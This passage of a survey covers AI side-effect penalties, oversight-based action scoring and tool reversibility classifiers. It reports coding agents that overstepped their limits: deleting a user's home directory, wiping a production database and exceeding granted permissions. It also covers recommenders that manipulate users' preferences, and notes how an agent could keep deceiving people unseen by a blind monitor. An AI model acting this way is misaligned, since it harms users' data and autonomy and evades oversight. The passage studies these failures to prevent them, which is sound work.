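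Random rewards like those in the gridworlds would have taken far too long to learn, so Turner and colleagues generated a single auxiliary reward without any human labels. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and stored what it saw. They used those pictures to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each picture into a single number and then tries to redraw the picture from it. That number became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned Q_aux, the amount of this reward the agent could collect after each action. For the last 3.9 million steps the agent trained on

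R(s, a) − λ · |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, do nothing)|

with λ rising gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. Nobody had picked the auxiliary reward for any connection with green cells. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 28% | Higher |
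| Make grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Make grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from the starting state, also kept side effects low in the three tasks without random yellow cells, but it reduced reward more. When yellow cells appear at random, the grid changes whatever the agent does, and the agent with the cruder penalty wandered around and usually received no reward.

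Wainwright and Eckersley had expected that avoiding side effects would always reduce task performance. An extra constraint can't raise the reward of an agent that already acts optimally, but these agents were still learning. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide them towards good behaviour. In the task with extra green cells, though, the penalised agent earned less reward and took about 780 steps per episode, against 472 without the penalty.

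The 28% figure is not robust. In a second set of runs on the same task, with newly generated boards, just over half of the side effects remained under the penalty, and the agent earned 98% of the reward. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of training boards, and the main comparison tested each agent on the boards it had trained on. The penalty also offers no protection during the first 1.1 million steps, while the agent is still learning the auxiliary reward.

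It is also unclear why the method works. Turner and colleagues think that destroying patterns lowers the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, so one auxiliary reward is enough to detect the damage. If so, adding more auxiliary rewards should do no harm, but agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one. In the much smaller gridworlds, agents had needed about five, and Turner and colleagues had no firm explanation for these results.

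They had more success with λ, which they tuned only on the first task in the table. The same setting reduced side effects in the other three. A final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Side effects matter partly because people will want other things done in the same place afterwards. A robot that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this into a reward for what the agent could still do next:

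auxiliary reward = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent needs to complete it from state s. The weight β sets how much later tasks matter compared with the current one. D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended. Before that, it is 1 − γ, which is the probability in the formula that any given step is the last. Each later task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

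Suppose there are only two possible later tasks, each five steps away, and one of them needs the vase. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, an agent that finishes with the vase intact receives ½(0.59 + 0.59) = 0.59, while an agent that has broken it receives ½(0 + 0.59), or about 0.30. The designer only has to allow for a wide range of later tasks, without mentioning vases in the reward.

By itself, this reward again gives the agent a reason to interfere in the sushi restaurant, because saving the dish keeps later tasks possible. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents then pursue the same goal, and the real agent is rewarded only when both have reached it. If the real agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the discounted reward for the task is γ^max(N, N′). If the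 task requires a dish that was eaten under the baseline policy, N′ is infinite, so the agent gets no reward for saving the dish.

In a world without chance events, this version gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability. It adds a reason for the penalty and a proof that an agent with no current task can do no better than to follow the baseline policy. The proof does not extend to worlds with chance events.

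Krakovna and colleagues tested the method only on gridworlds. One was a puzzle in which an agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes where nobody can retrieve them. The exact calculation ran out of memory on the largest board. They also trained a neural network to estimate how quickly the agent could reach any goal from any state.

| Board | Side effects with no auxiliary reward | Later tasks, exact | Later tasks, estimated by a network |
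|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Out of memory | 1.04 |

The network made the largest board feasible, but it left 35% of the side effects there, compared with 12% on the vase board. On the sushi board, the agent with the network interfered 0.05 times per episode when the method included the reference agent and 0.64 times when it did not. Krakovna and colleagues chose β without looking at side effects. They took the highest value that still let the agent finish its task, or earn at least 90% of the reward when it used the network. A designer could do the same in practice.

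Like attainable utility preservation, this method counts only the agent's own abilities, as *Be Considerate* (2021) points out. A robot that locked the kitchen and kept the only key would therefore lose no reward.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

A language-model agent that manages someone's email can't spend a million steps exploring the inbox at random to learn auxiliary values. Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but avoids this exploration by replacing the Q-values with scores from smaller models.

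At each step, the main model gives every available action a a score U(s, a). One action, a₀, is the baseline, which the method assumes is safe. Several smaller models, the overseers, also score each action, and qᵢ(s, a) is the score from overseer i. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

and the system takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), choosing the baseline in a tie.

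Suppose a character in a game wants to get into a castle. The main model gives "bribe the guard" 8 points and "wait until morning", the baseline, 5. The overseers' scores for the two actions differ by 12 points in total. At λ = 0 the system offers the bribe. At λ = 0.25 the bribe is worth 8 − 0.25 × 12 = 5, so the system waits. In general, an action loses to the baseline once

λ ≥ (U(s, a) − U(s, a₀)) / Δ(s, a)

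If there are finitely many situations and actions, these ratios have a largest value, λ̄, which we set to zero if no action scores above its baseline. If λ is at least λ̄ and Δ is above zero for every action other than the baseline, the system takes the baseline action in every situation. If the overseers all score a harmful action exactly as they score the baseline, no value of λ will rule it out.

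The penalty no longer measures options, because the overseers can be prompted to score anything. The absolute value also loses its original purpose of penalising gains in the agent's power. Here it penalises an action that the overseers consider kinder than the baseline as heavily as one they consider crueller by the same amount.

After each step, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts λ:

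new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The target α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. In this example, α = 0.15, η = 0.1, λ starts at 0, and the castle guard is present at every step. A bribe has a loss of 1 and waiting has a loss of 0.

| Step | λ | Bribe's score after the penalty | Action | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.00 | Bribe | 0 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 |
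| 2 | 0.085 | 6.98 | Bribe | 0.085 + 0.085 = 0.170 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 5.96 | Bribe | 0.170 + 0.085 = 0.255 |
| 4 | 0.255 | 4.94 | Wait | 0.255 − 0.015 = 0.240 |

At step 5 the bribe is worth 5.12, so the system offers it again. Each safe step lowers λ a little until bribing again scores higher than the safe action, and over a long game the system bribes the guard about once every six or seven steps. The target therefore works as an allowance, which the system uses up if bribing continues to offer extra reward.

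The same arithmetic gives the guarantee. Adding up all the adjustments shows that the average loss over the first n steps equals α + (final λ − starting λ)/(ηn). Once λ reaches λ̄, the system takes only baseline actions, the loss is zero and λ cannot rise further, so λ never exceeds λ̄ by more than one adjustment. Hence, with λ₀ as the starting value,

average loss over n steps ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

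In the castle example, the limit after 100 steps is 0.15 + 3.5/100 = 18.5%. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has arranged.

Adjusting λ helps most when the level of danger changes. Overman and Bayati compared their method with attainable utility preservation at a fixed λ, in a gridworld where an agent crosses land with dense wildlife in summer and sparse wildlife in winter. About 23% of each agent's steps were harmful, but the agent that adjusted λ earned a total reward of 70, while the fixed-λ agent earned 62. In one winter run, the fixed-λ agent stood still for up to 33 steps at a time.

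### The MACHIAVELLI games

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and picks an action from a list. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes its three measures of harm. The first counts ethical violations of 13 kinds, including deception, stealing and killing. The second, power, adds up the agent's physical energy, money, social influence and effect on others' well-being. The third, disutility, counts the scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off.

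Chasing points makes agents behave worse in these games. On ten of them, Mujtaba and colleagues found that an agent trained by reinforcement learning earned 30% of the available points, compared with 12% for an agent that chose at random, but committed 62% more violations than the random agent. The benchmark's creators had already tried an "artificial conscience". During training, a language model rates each action for harm, and the agent's Q-value falls by a set amount if the rating passes a threshold. This agent earned 28% of the points and committed 6% more violations than the random agent. Mujtaba and colleagues instead steer a trained agent by mixing its action probabilities with probabilities derived from a harm classifier. This method needs no retraining. With equal weights, it reduced violations to the random agent's level, but points fell to 16%.

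Overman and Bayati tested their method on two of the games, with ten runs of 100 steps at each setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet counted the violations in each action. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. An action's loss was the number of violations it had beyond the baseline.

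| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

On the first game, a target of 15% cut violations by about two fifths without visibly reducing reward. The 5% target reduced reward by about a quarter, although rewards at that setting varied widely between runs. Overman and Bayati suggest that ethical play often coincides with high scores in the first game. That evidently does not hold for the second game, where even the loosest target reduced reward by a fifth. They also tested the method on a code-editing task, where the rate of harmful edits again came close to the targets.

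The guarantee is loose after only 100 steps. In the first game's runs with a 5% target, λ peaked at 0.82 on average. If λ̄ were 0.8, the bound after 100 steps would be 5% + 9%, or 14%, and the extra term would take 900 steps to fall to one percentage point. The observed 6.2% is well below this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes a loss of at most 1, but an action can involve several more violations than the mildest alternative.

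### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof assumes that the baseline action has no loss, but a baseline can be harmful, as inaction is on a motorway. In the MACHIAVELLI test, the same model counted the violations and chose the baseline, so the baseline was safe by construction. A system that can find the least harmful action at every step already has much of what it needs to behave well, and the overseers let it earn more reward than it would by always taking that action. Designers of an agent for real work may not have such a reliable way to identify a safe baseline.

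The system must also observe its losses. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D steps adds only D/n to the bound, and that random errors average out over time. Consistent errors, however, do not average out. If the model that counts violations never detects a certain kind of deception, the system can keep deceiving people in that way while its recorded loss stays at zero and λ continues to fall.

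Rare catastrophes are harder to prevent, because λ rises only after harm has happened. A target of 0.1% over 10,000 actions permits ten harmful ones, and the average is the same whether those are ten rude emails or ten deleted databases. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions.

### Agents that use real tools

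Side effects are also common when agents do office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 language models, from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a series of meetings when asked to cancel one. The rate was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests that the agent should have clarified before acting. Excluding those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% and had little relation to how often the models completed the task.

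The test's creators specified the permitted changes for every task, although general impact penalties were meant to make such lists unnecessary. Most recent attempts to reduce side effects in language-model agents also rely on rules or labels that people write. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks, using a program that deducted reward for each forbidden action, such as a destructive command. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The model solved only about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's success. When they trained the model with the penalty but no reward for success, task success fell to zero in every run, much as the SafeLife agent stopped moving when λ was too high.

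Labels on tools could make such rules more general. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, labelled each tool in a simulated office by whether it computes something, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or does something irreversible. They trained small models to ask for confirmation before any irreversible action. The models learned to ask when using the tools they had trained on, but asked much less often with unfamiliar ones. They had never seen the labels and had learned to ask based on the tools' names. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

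*POLAR* (2026) comes closest to the older idea of reachability. Before an agent makes a tool call, the system searches for later calls that would undo it. An action with an exact inverse gets the full reversibility score, and one that the agent can only compensate for loses points in proportion to what can't be recovered. If a refund returned 80% of the price, for example, a purchase might score 0.8. An action that can be undone only under some condition, such as before a deadline, keeps its score while the condition holds and drops to zero afterwards. Actions that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system also score zero. The system uses these scores to block calls that are hard to reverse. The search avoids the millions of training steps that SafeLife required because people have already annotated which tools reverse which others. If an annotation is missing or mistaken,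 the score will be wrong.

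## Training coding agents not to destroy data

In July 2026 the software developer Joey Kudish gave a task to a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, it completed the task correctly, then began a cleanup that Kudish had not requested. A subagent working for the main agent received a wrong or incomplete path and started deleting files from Kudish's home directory, the folder for his own documents. Kudish restored the files from backups.

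Another developer, Bruno Lemos, reported damage to a production database, which is a database that a live service depends on. In a screenshot, the model's message attributes the loss to integration tests that it had run by mistake. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and these cleared the database's tables. OpenAI explained the deleted home directories by saying that some users had given the model full access to their machines. The model tried to point HOME, the setting that stores the home directory's location, at a temporary folder, but deleted the real home directory instead.

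### Why passing tests does not protect files

A system card is a developer's report on how it trained and tested a model. *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes codex-1, the model behind OpenAI's Codex coding agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1 to write code in a human style, follow instructions precisely, and keep running tests until they passed.

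Suppose the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. Halfway through the task, the user edits a file in a way that conflicts with the agent's plan. If the agent overwrites the edit, the tests pass 95% of the time. If it works around the edit, they pass 80% of the time. Overwriting earns 0.15 more reward per task on average, so training favours it. The user's edit affects the score, so the agent has an instrumental incentive to get rid of it.

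The home directory is different because its contents don't affect the tests. Deleting it is a side effect, like breaking the vase in the living room, and doesn't change the reward. If the agent trains in disposable copies of a project, with nobody else's documents nearby, it also never encounters a situation where it could learn to be careful.

### A simulated user who edits the same files

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made during the task. Simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" are also risky, because common ways of carrying them out, such as `rm -rf` and `git reset --hard`, permanently delete files or discard uncommitted changes. To address this, OpenAI used a "user model" during reinforcement learning to simulate a person on the same project making edits that conflicted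 with the agent's (*GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, 2025). The agent received a reward if it finished the episode without reverting the simulated user's edits.

In the example above, a bonus of more than 0.15 for keeping the user's edit would make working around the edit the better choice. OpenAI's short description doesn't give the size of the real reward or its weight relative to finishing the task. The company also built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions.

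| Model | Date | Avoidance score | What OpenAI reported changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 2025 | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 2025 | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | Training with a simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | Same training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | Same training, plus cautious prompting |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | Further training on undoing only its own work |
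| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | Same further training |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | No extra cautious prompting |

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the training. GPT-5.1-Codex scored 4 points above its predecessor before OpenAI reported using a simulated user, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only 5 more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) shows that GPT-5.2-Codex gained a single point with the same procedure. The largest jump, 12 points, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the command-line version of Codex also got new prompting at that point, meant to make the model resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

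OpenAI tried to train GPT-5.6 to be cautious without such prompts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.83 for Sol, compared with 0.88 for a recent version of GPT-5.5. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73.

*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that a score of 88% still means failure in 12% of cases. The model therefore still fails fairly often in the situation for which OpenAI trained it. The 12% doesn't estimate how often the model destroys data in everyday use, because OpenAI deliberately plants conflicting changes and data in the test.

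A model could also get a perfect avoidance score by doing nothing, so in July OpenAI added a stricter measure that counts a run as a success only if the model completes the task and overwrites nothing it shouldn't. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. Sol left the user's data alone but failed to complete the task correctly in 39% of its runs, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5. Sol wrongly overwrote data more often, but in the runs where it didn't, it completed the task slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did (53% against 50%).

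### From keeping edits to cleaning up

A coding agent that has worked on a project for hours may have to remove its own changes while keeping everyone else's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training for this. Agents learned to revert their own work at the end of long episodes while protecting a simulated user's work, including work they had not been told to protect. The test used long, difficult sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds results for the next model.

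| Model | Removed exactly its own changes | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the earlier test, 12 points above GPT-5.2-Codex. On the cleanup test, it did worse than GPT-5.2-Codex and preserved the user's work only 8% of the time. It had learned to leave a user's new edits alone, but this did not carry over to cleaning up, although both require distinguishing the user's work from its own. Scores rose after OpenAI trained models directly on cleaning up, but even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in more than 40% of cases.

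OpenAI also estimates how often models misbehave in ordinary work. It takes recordings of its own staff's coding sessions, cuts them off partway, and lets a new model continue with simulated tools. A monitoring model grades the last turn for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data. In April, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking each reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. But GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 Thinking to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on which code it could change, or act when the user had only asked a question.

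*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in a later round of this simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved destructively in 0.019% of cases (about one in 5,300) and GPT-5.5 in 0.003% (about one in 33,000). Vaughan also quotes OpenAI's diagnosis, from a card published before the July incidents, that Sol was "assuming that actions are allowed unless they are explicitly and unambiguously prohibited." Kudish had not prohibited a cleanup. The simulated-user reward would not have discouraged this one either, because that reward concerns edits made during the task, not old files elsewhere on the machine.

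The next generation appears to be better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions, including ones that lose data, in realistic browsing and office settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a related test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could get further by going beyond the target it is allowed to work on. Sol exceeded its permission 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The test concerns permission in general, so it does not show how often Astra would delete the wrong files. A LessWrong commentary on the model's system card, *GPT-6 Astra*, judges that Sol was much worse in this area than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models.

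OpenAI also trains its models to ask for confirmation before risky steps when they operate a computer. Since GPT-5.4, the rules about when to ask have come partly from the instructions that accompany each session. OpenAI or an outside developer can therefore change those rules without retraining the model, but someone still has to decide which actions are risky enough to need confirmation. Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, 0.99 on important messages and 0.93 on other actions.

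### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Engineers can build that decision into the tools. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file. Others can be undone exactly, such as creating a file, which the agent can then delete. A compensable action can't be undone exactly, but a further step can leave things in an acceptable state, as when the agent sends a correction after a mistaken email. A permanent action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, has no practical remedy.

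Suppose that a user changes the instructions while the agent is working, and something the agent has already done no longer fits. According to what Zhai and colleagues call the irreversibility cost principle, the class of that action sets the least that the change can cost:

- If the action changed nothing, there is nothing to undo.
- If it is exactly undoable, the cost is that of the reverse action, which is usually small.
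- If it is compensable, some further cost is unavoidable.
- If it is permanent, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions.

These costs depend on what the agent has already done, so a better planner cannot reduce them afterwards. In the following example, an online shop asks an agent to replace its old price list and prepare a sale that starts on Friday. The costs are illustrative.

| Step | What the agent does | Class | Cost of taking it back |
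|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files in the shop's folder | No change | 0 |
| 2 | Creates a file of sale prices | Exactly undoable | 1 |
| 3 | Books an advert for Friday | Compensable | 20, a cancellation fee |
| 4 | Drafts a web page announcing Friday | Exactly undoable | 1 |
| 5 | Emails customers about Friday | Compensable | 5, a correction |
| 6 | Deletes the old price list, with no backup | Permanent | Impossible |

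After step 6, the owner moves the sale to Monday. The advert, the page and the email are now wrong, and correcting them costs 20 + 1 + 5 = 26. If the owner had asked for the change after step 2, it would have cost nothing. If the owner instead cancels the sale and wants the old prices back, the agent can't restore them because it deleted the old list at step 6. It could have restored them if it had archived the list instead, or delayed the deletion until the owner had approved everything else.

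Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for recovering from such changes. The agent finds the earliest compensable or permanent action that conflicts with the new instructions, keeps everything before it, takes back everything from that point on, and makes a new plan. In the Monday case it keeps steps 1 and 2. Zhai and colleagues prove that no other single cut-off point makes recovery easier, provided that recovery gets harder the further back the agent goes. But under this rule the agent also tries to take back step 6, although the deletion is compatible with a Monday sale. An agent that decided separately for each action whether to take it back would avoid this.

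An experiment tested the rule in 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps such as planning an event or arranging travel. With the rule, the agent did about as well as when it restarted from the beginning, and it discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Each simulated tool was labeled with its class, so the experiment did not test the effect of wrong labels.

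### Estimating reversibility before acting

Reinforcement learning researchers had earlier tried to teach agents about reversibility from experience. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to estimate how well it could return to its starting state, so that it could stop before entering a state it couldn't return from. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict which of two states comes first. If a robot's recordings always show a vase intact before it is broken, breaking it is probably irreversible, whereas a door can appear open and then closed, or closed and then open. Both methods estimate a degree of reversibility instead of giving a yes or no, but they need experience to learn from, and an agent that gathered it on a production database could destroy data.

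*POLAR* also gives actions a graded score, but derives it from the annotations described in the previous section, which people write for each tool. It multiplies the score by the annotator's confidence, a number between 0 and 1. If an airline refunds 85% of a ticket and the annotator's confidence is 0.9, booking the ticket scores 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. The system refuses any call that scores below 0.80, so it would block the booking. A series of calls receives the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one permanent action gives the whole series a score of zero.

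Kang and colleagues tested their system, *POLAR*, with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, but the strongest model's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.54. In the shop, GPT-OSS-120B's reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR scores actions only on whether they are recoverable, so it can block what the customer asked for. Task reward also doesn't show how much harm the refusals prevented. Asking the customer for confirmation might lose less useful work, but the comparison covered only outright refusal.

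### How a classification can be wrong

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 real tools into five classes, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for those hardest to undo. R4 includes any message to outsiders, because deleting a message does not make people forget it. An action counts as exactly undoable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

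People can disagree about whether a tool meets these conditions. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, so the review was not an independent check and does not give an error rate. Of the reviewed ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The sample contained all 31 tools originally labelled exactly undoable, but the review put only two tools in that class. Disagreement was greatest in this class, which is the one a designer would most want to rely on when letting an agent act alone.

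The finer classes also did not reduce interruptions in harmless runs. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained attacks by outsiders. In the 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a simple rule that asks before every change. It stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while the simple rule stopped 18. It stopped the other 11 only because it treated retrieving a web page as a possible data leak.

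Undoing an action can also destroy data. In one set of file experiments, the agent edited a file, a colleague then edited it too, and the system restored the copy saved before the agent's edit, which erased the colleague's work. A merge that compared the versions kept both people's work if they had edited separate paragraphs, and did not go ahead if the edits overlapped. In a database, the agent could undo the creation of a table by deleting it, but this also deleted a row that someone had since added. Whether an action can be safely undone therefore depends on what other people have done in the meantime, which a fixed label cannot record.

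Coding agents make classification harder still because they do much of their work through a command line, a single tool that can list files or erase a disk. The classifier therefore has to assess the contents of each command. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, may change something. Lemos's data loss began with a command to run tests. That command looks harmless unless the classifier also has information that the tests empty a database and that the database is live.

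### When care is enough

Limiting what an agent can change protects data without requiring a correct label for every action. By default, Codex agents run in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which they can change files only inside the current project. This protects the home directory even when the model is wrong about a path, but users can switch the sandbox off to get more done, and it does not protect the files inside the project. The safety of those files depends on the model acting carefully, on backups, or on tools that keep deleted data for a while.

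*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) compares how models and tools affect a related kind of irreversible mistake, doing something twice. For example, an agent charges a customer's card and receives no reply. Li ran 25,930 simulated episodes of this kind with nine models. When the charge had gone through but the confirmation was missing, the agent could find out by checking the account. The strongest models checked, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, while weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

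When the request was still on its way, the account showed no charge, so the agent sent it again and both requests went through. The strongest models did this in 56% of episodes. Without a known limit on the delay, even a careful agent cannot solve this problem, because a lost request and a delayed one look the same to it. A policy that always retries after a lost request will also retry after a sufficiently delayed one.

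Training is most useful for preventing deletions that the agent could have recognised as mistakes. For example, a careful agent can check whether a path leads to the home directory before it deletes anything. But it may have no way to discover that a colleague still needs an unlabelled file, and then only tools that keep backups or make deletion recoverable will help.

The tools in Li's experiment still relied on the agent to use them correctly. Li let agents attach a unique key to each request, and the service carried out requests with the same key only once. The share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it before retrying.

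## Recommender systems that shape the preferences they are scored on

A recommender system picks which videos, posts or products each user sees. It is rewarded for clicks, viewing time and other signs of engagement, which depend on what the user likes. Because what users see can change what they like, the system can raise its score either by satisfying users' existing tastes or by replacing them with tastes that are easier to satisfy. By contrast, a coding agent that deletes a home directory usually gains nothing by doing so.

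A recommender system can get more engagement from some user preferences than from others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. A platform may have more content for one taste than for another, and a strong liking for one kind of content may bring more engagement than a mild interest in many.

### A two-day example

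Suppose an app shows a user one video a day for two days and earns a point for each click. At first the user clicks on 60% of cookery videos and 40% of videos of people quarrelling. Cookery videos don't change the user's taste, but a quarrel video on the first day does, so that on the second day the user clicks on 90% of quarrel videos and only 30% of cookery videos.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected clicks |
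|---|---|---|
| Cookery | Cookery | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Cookery | Quarrel | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Quarrel | Cookery | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Quarrel | Quarrel | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 |

A recommender that maximises clicks over both days shows quarrels twice, giving up 0.2 clicks on the first day to gain 0.3 on the second. If the new taste lasts, the advantage grows with the number of days the recommender optimises over. Ten days of quarrels bring 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5 clicks, compared with 6 for ten days of cookery. In a causal influence diagram, a path would run from the choice of video through the user's taste to the clicks, so the recommender has an instrumental incentive to change that taste.

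*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that in a simple simulation of media recommendation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to make recommendations that changed what the simulated users liked.

### How a short-sighted learner picks up the incentive

If training counts only today's click, the recommender shows cookery, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. But Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that short-sighted training does not always remove the incentive to change users. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender can cause one by changing users' interests, or by leading some kinds of user to leave and others to come more often. Such a shift can also be welcome, as when a collision warning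 changes its own data because the driver brakes in time.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same. Their main example is population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once. An inner loop trains each copy in the ordinary way. Every few steps, an outer loop replaces the worst-performing fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

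Suppose twenty short-sighted recommenders each serve one user, and one of them happens to favour quarrels. Its inner loop pushes it towards cookery, which gets more clicks on the first day. But if the outer loop compares the recommenders by second-day clicks, this one scores 0.9 and the others 0.6, so it copies that one. Selection then favours recommenders that changed their user's taste, even though none of them planned ahead.

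To isolate the effect, Krueger and colleagues built a small test based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next step, so an agent trained only on its present reward should always defect. Defecting is the desired behaviour in this test, because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve the agent's own future situation, as in the quarrel video example. The agents almost always defected without an outer loop, but when population-based training served as the outer loop, large populations often learned to cooperate. A second test, in which a predictor could make one number easier to predict by deliberately getting another wrong, showed the same pattern.

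Agents sometimes learned to cooperate even when the outer loop selected after every step and so never compared later rewards. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation. An agent that usually cooperates probably cooperated last time too, so it probably receives 0 now, while one that usually defects receives −½. The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. They ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no weight on future reward and a random action 10% of the time. In three of five runs, the agent settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time.

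### Context swapping

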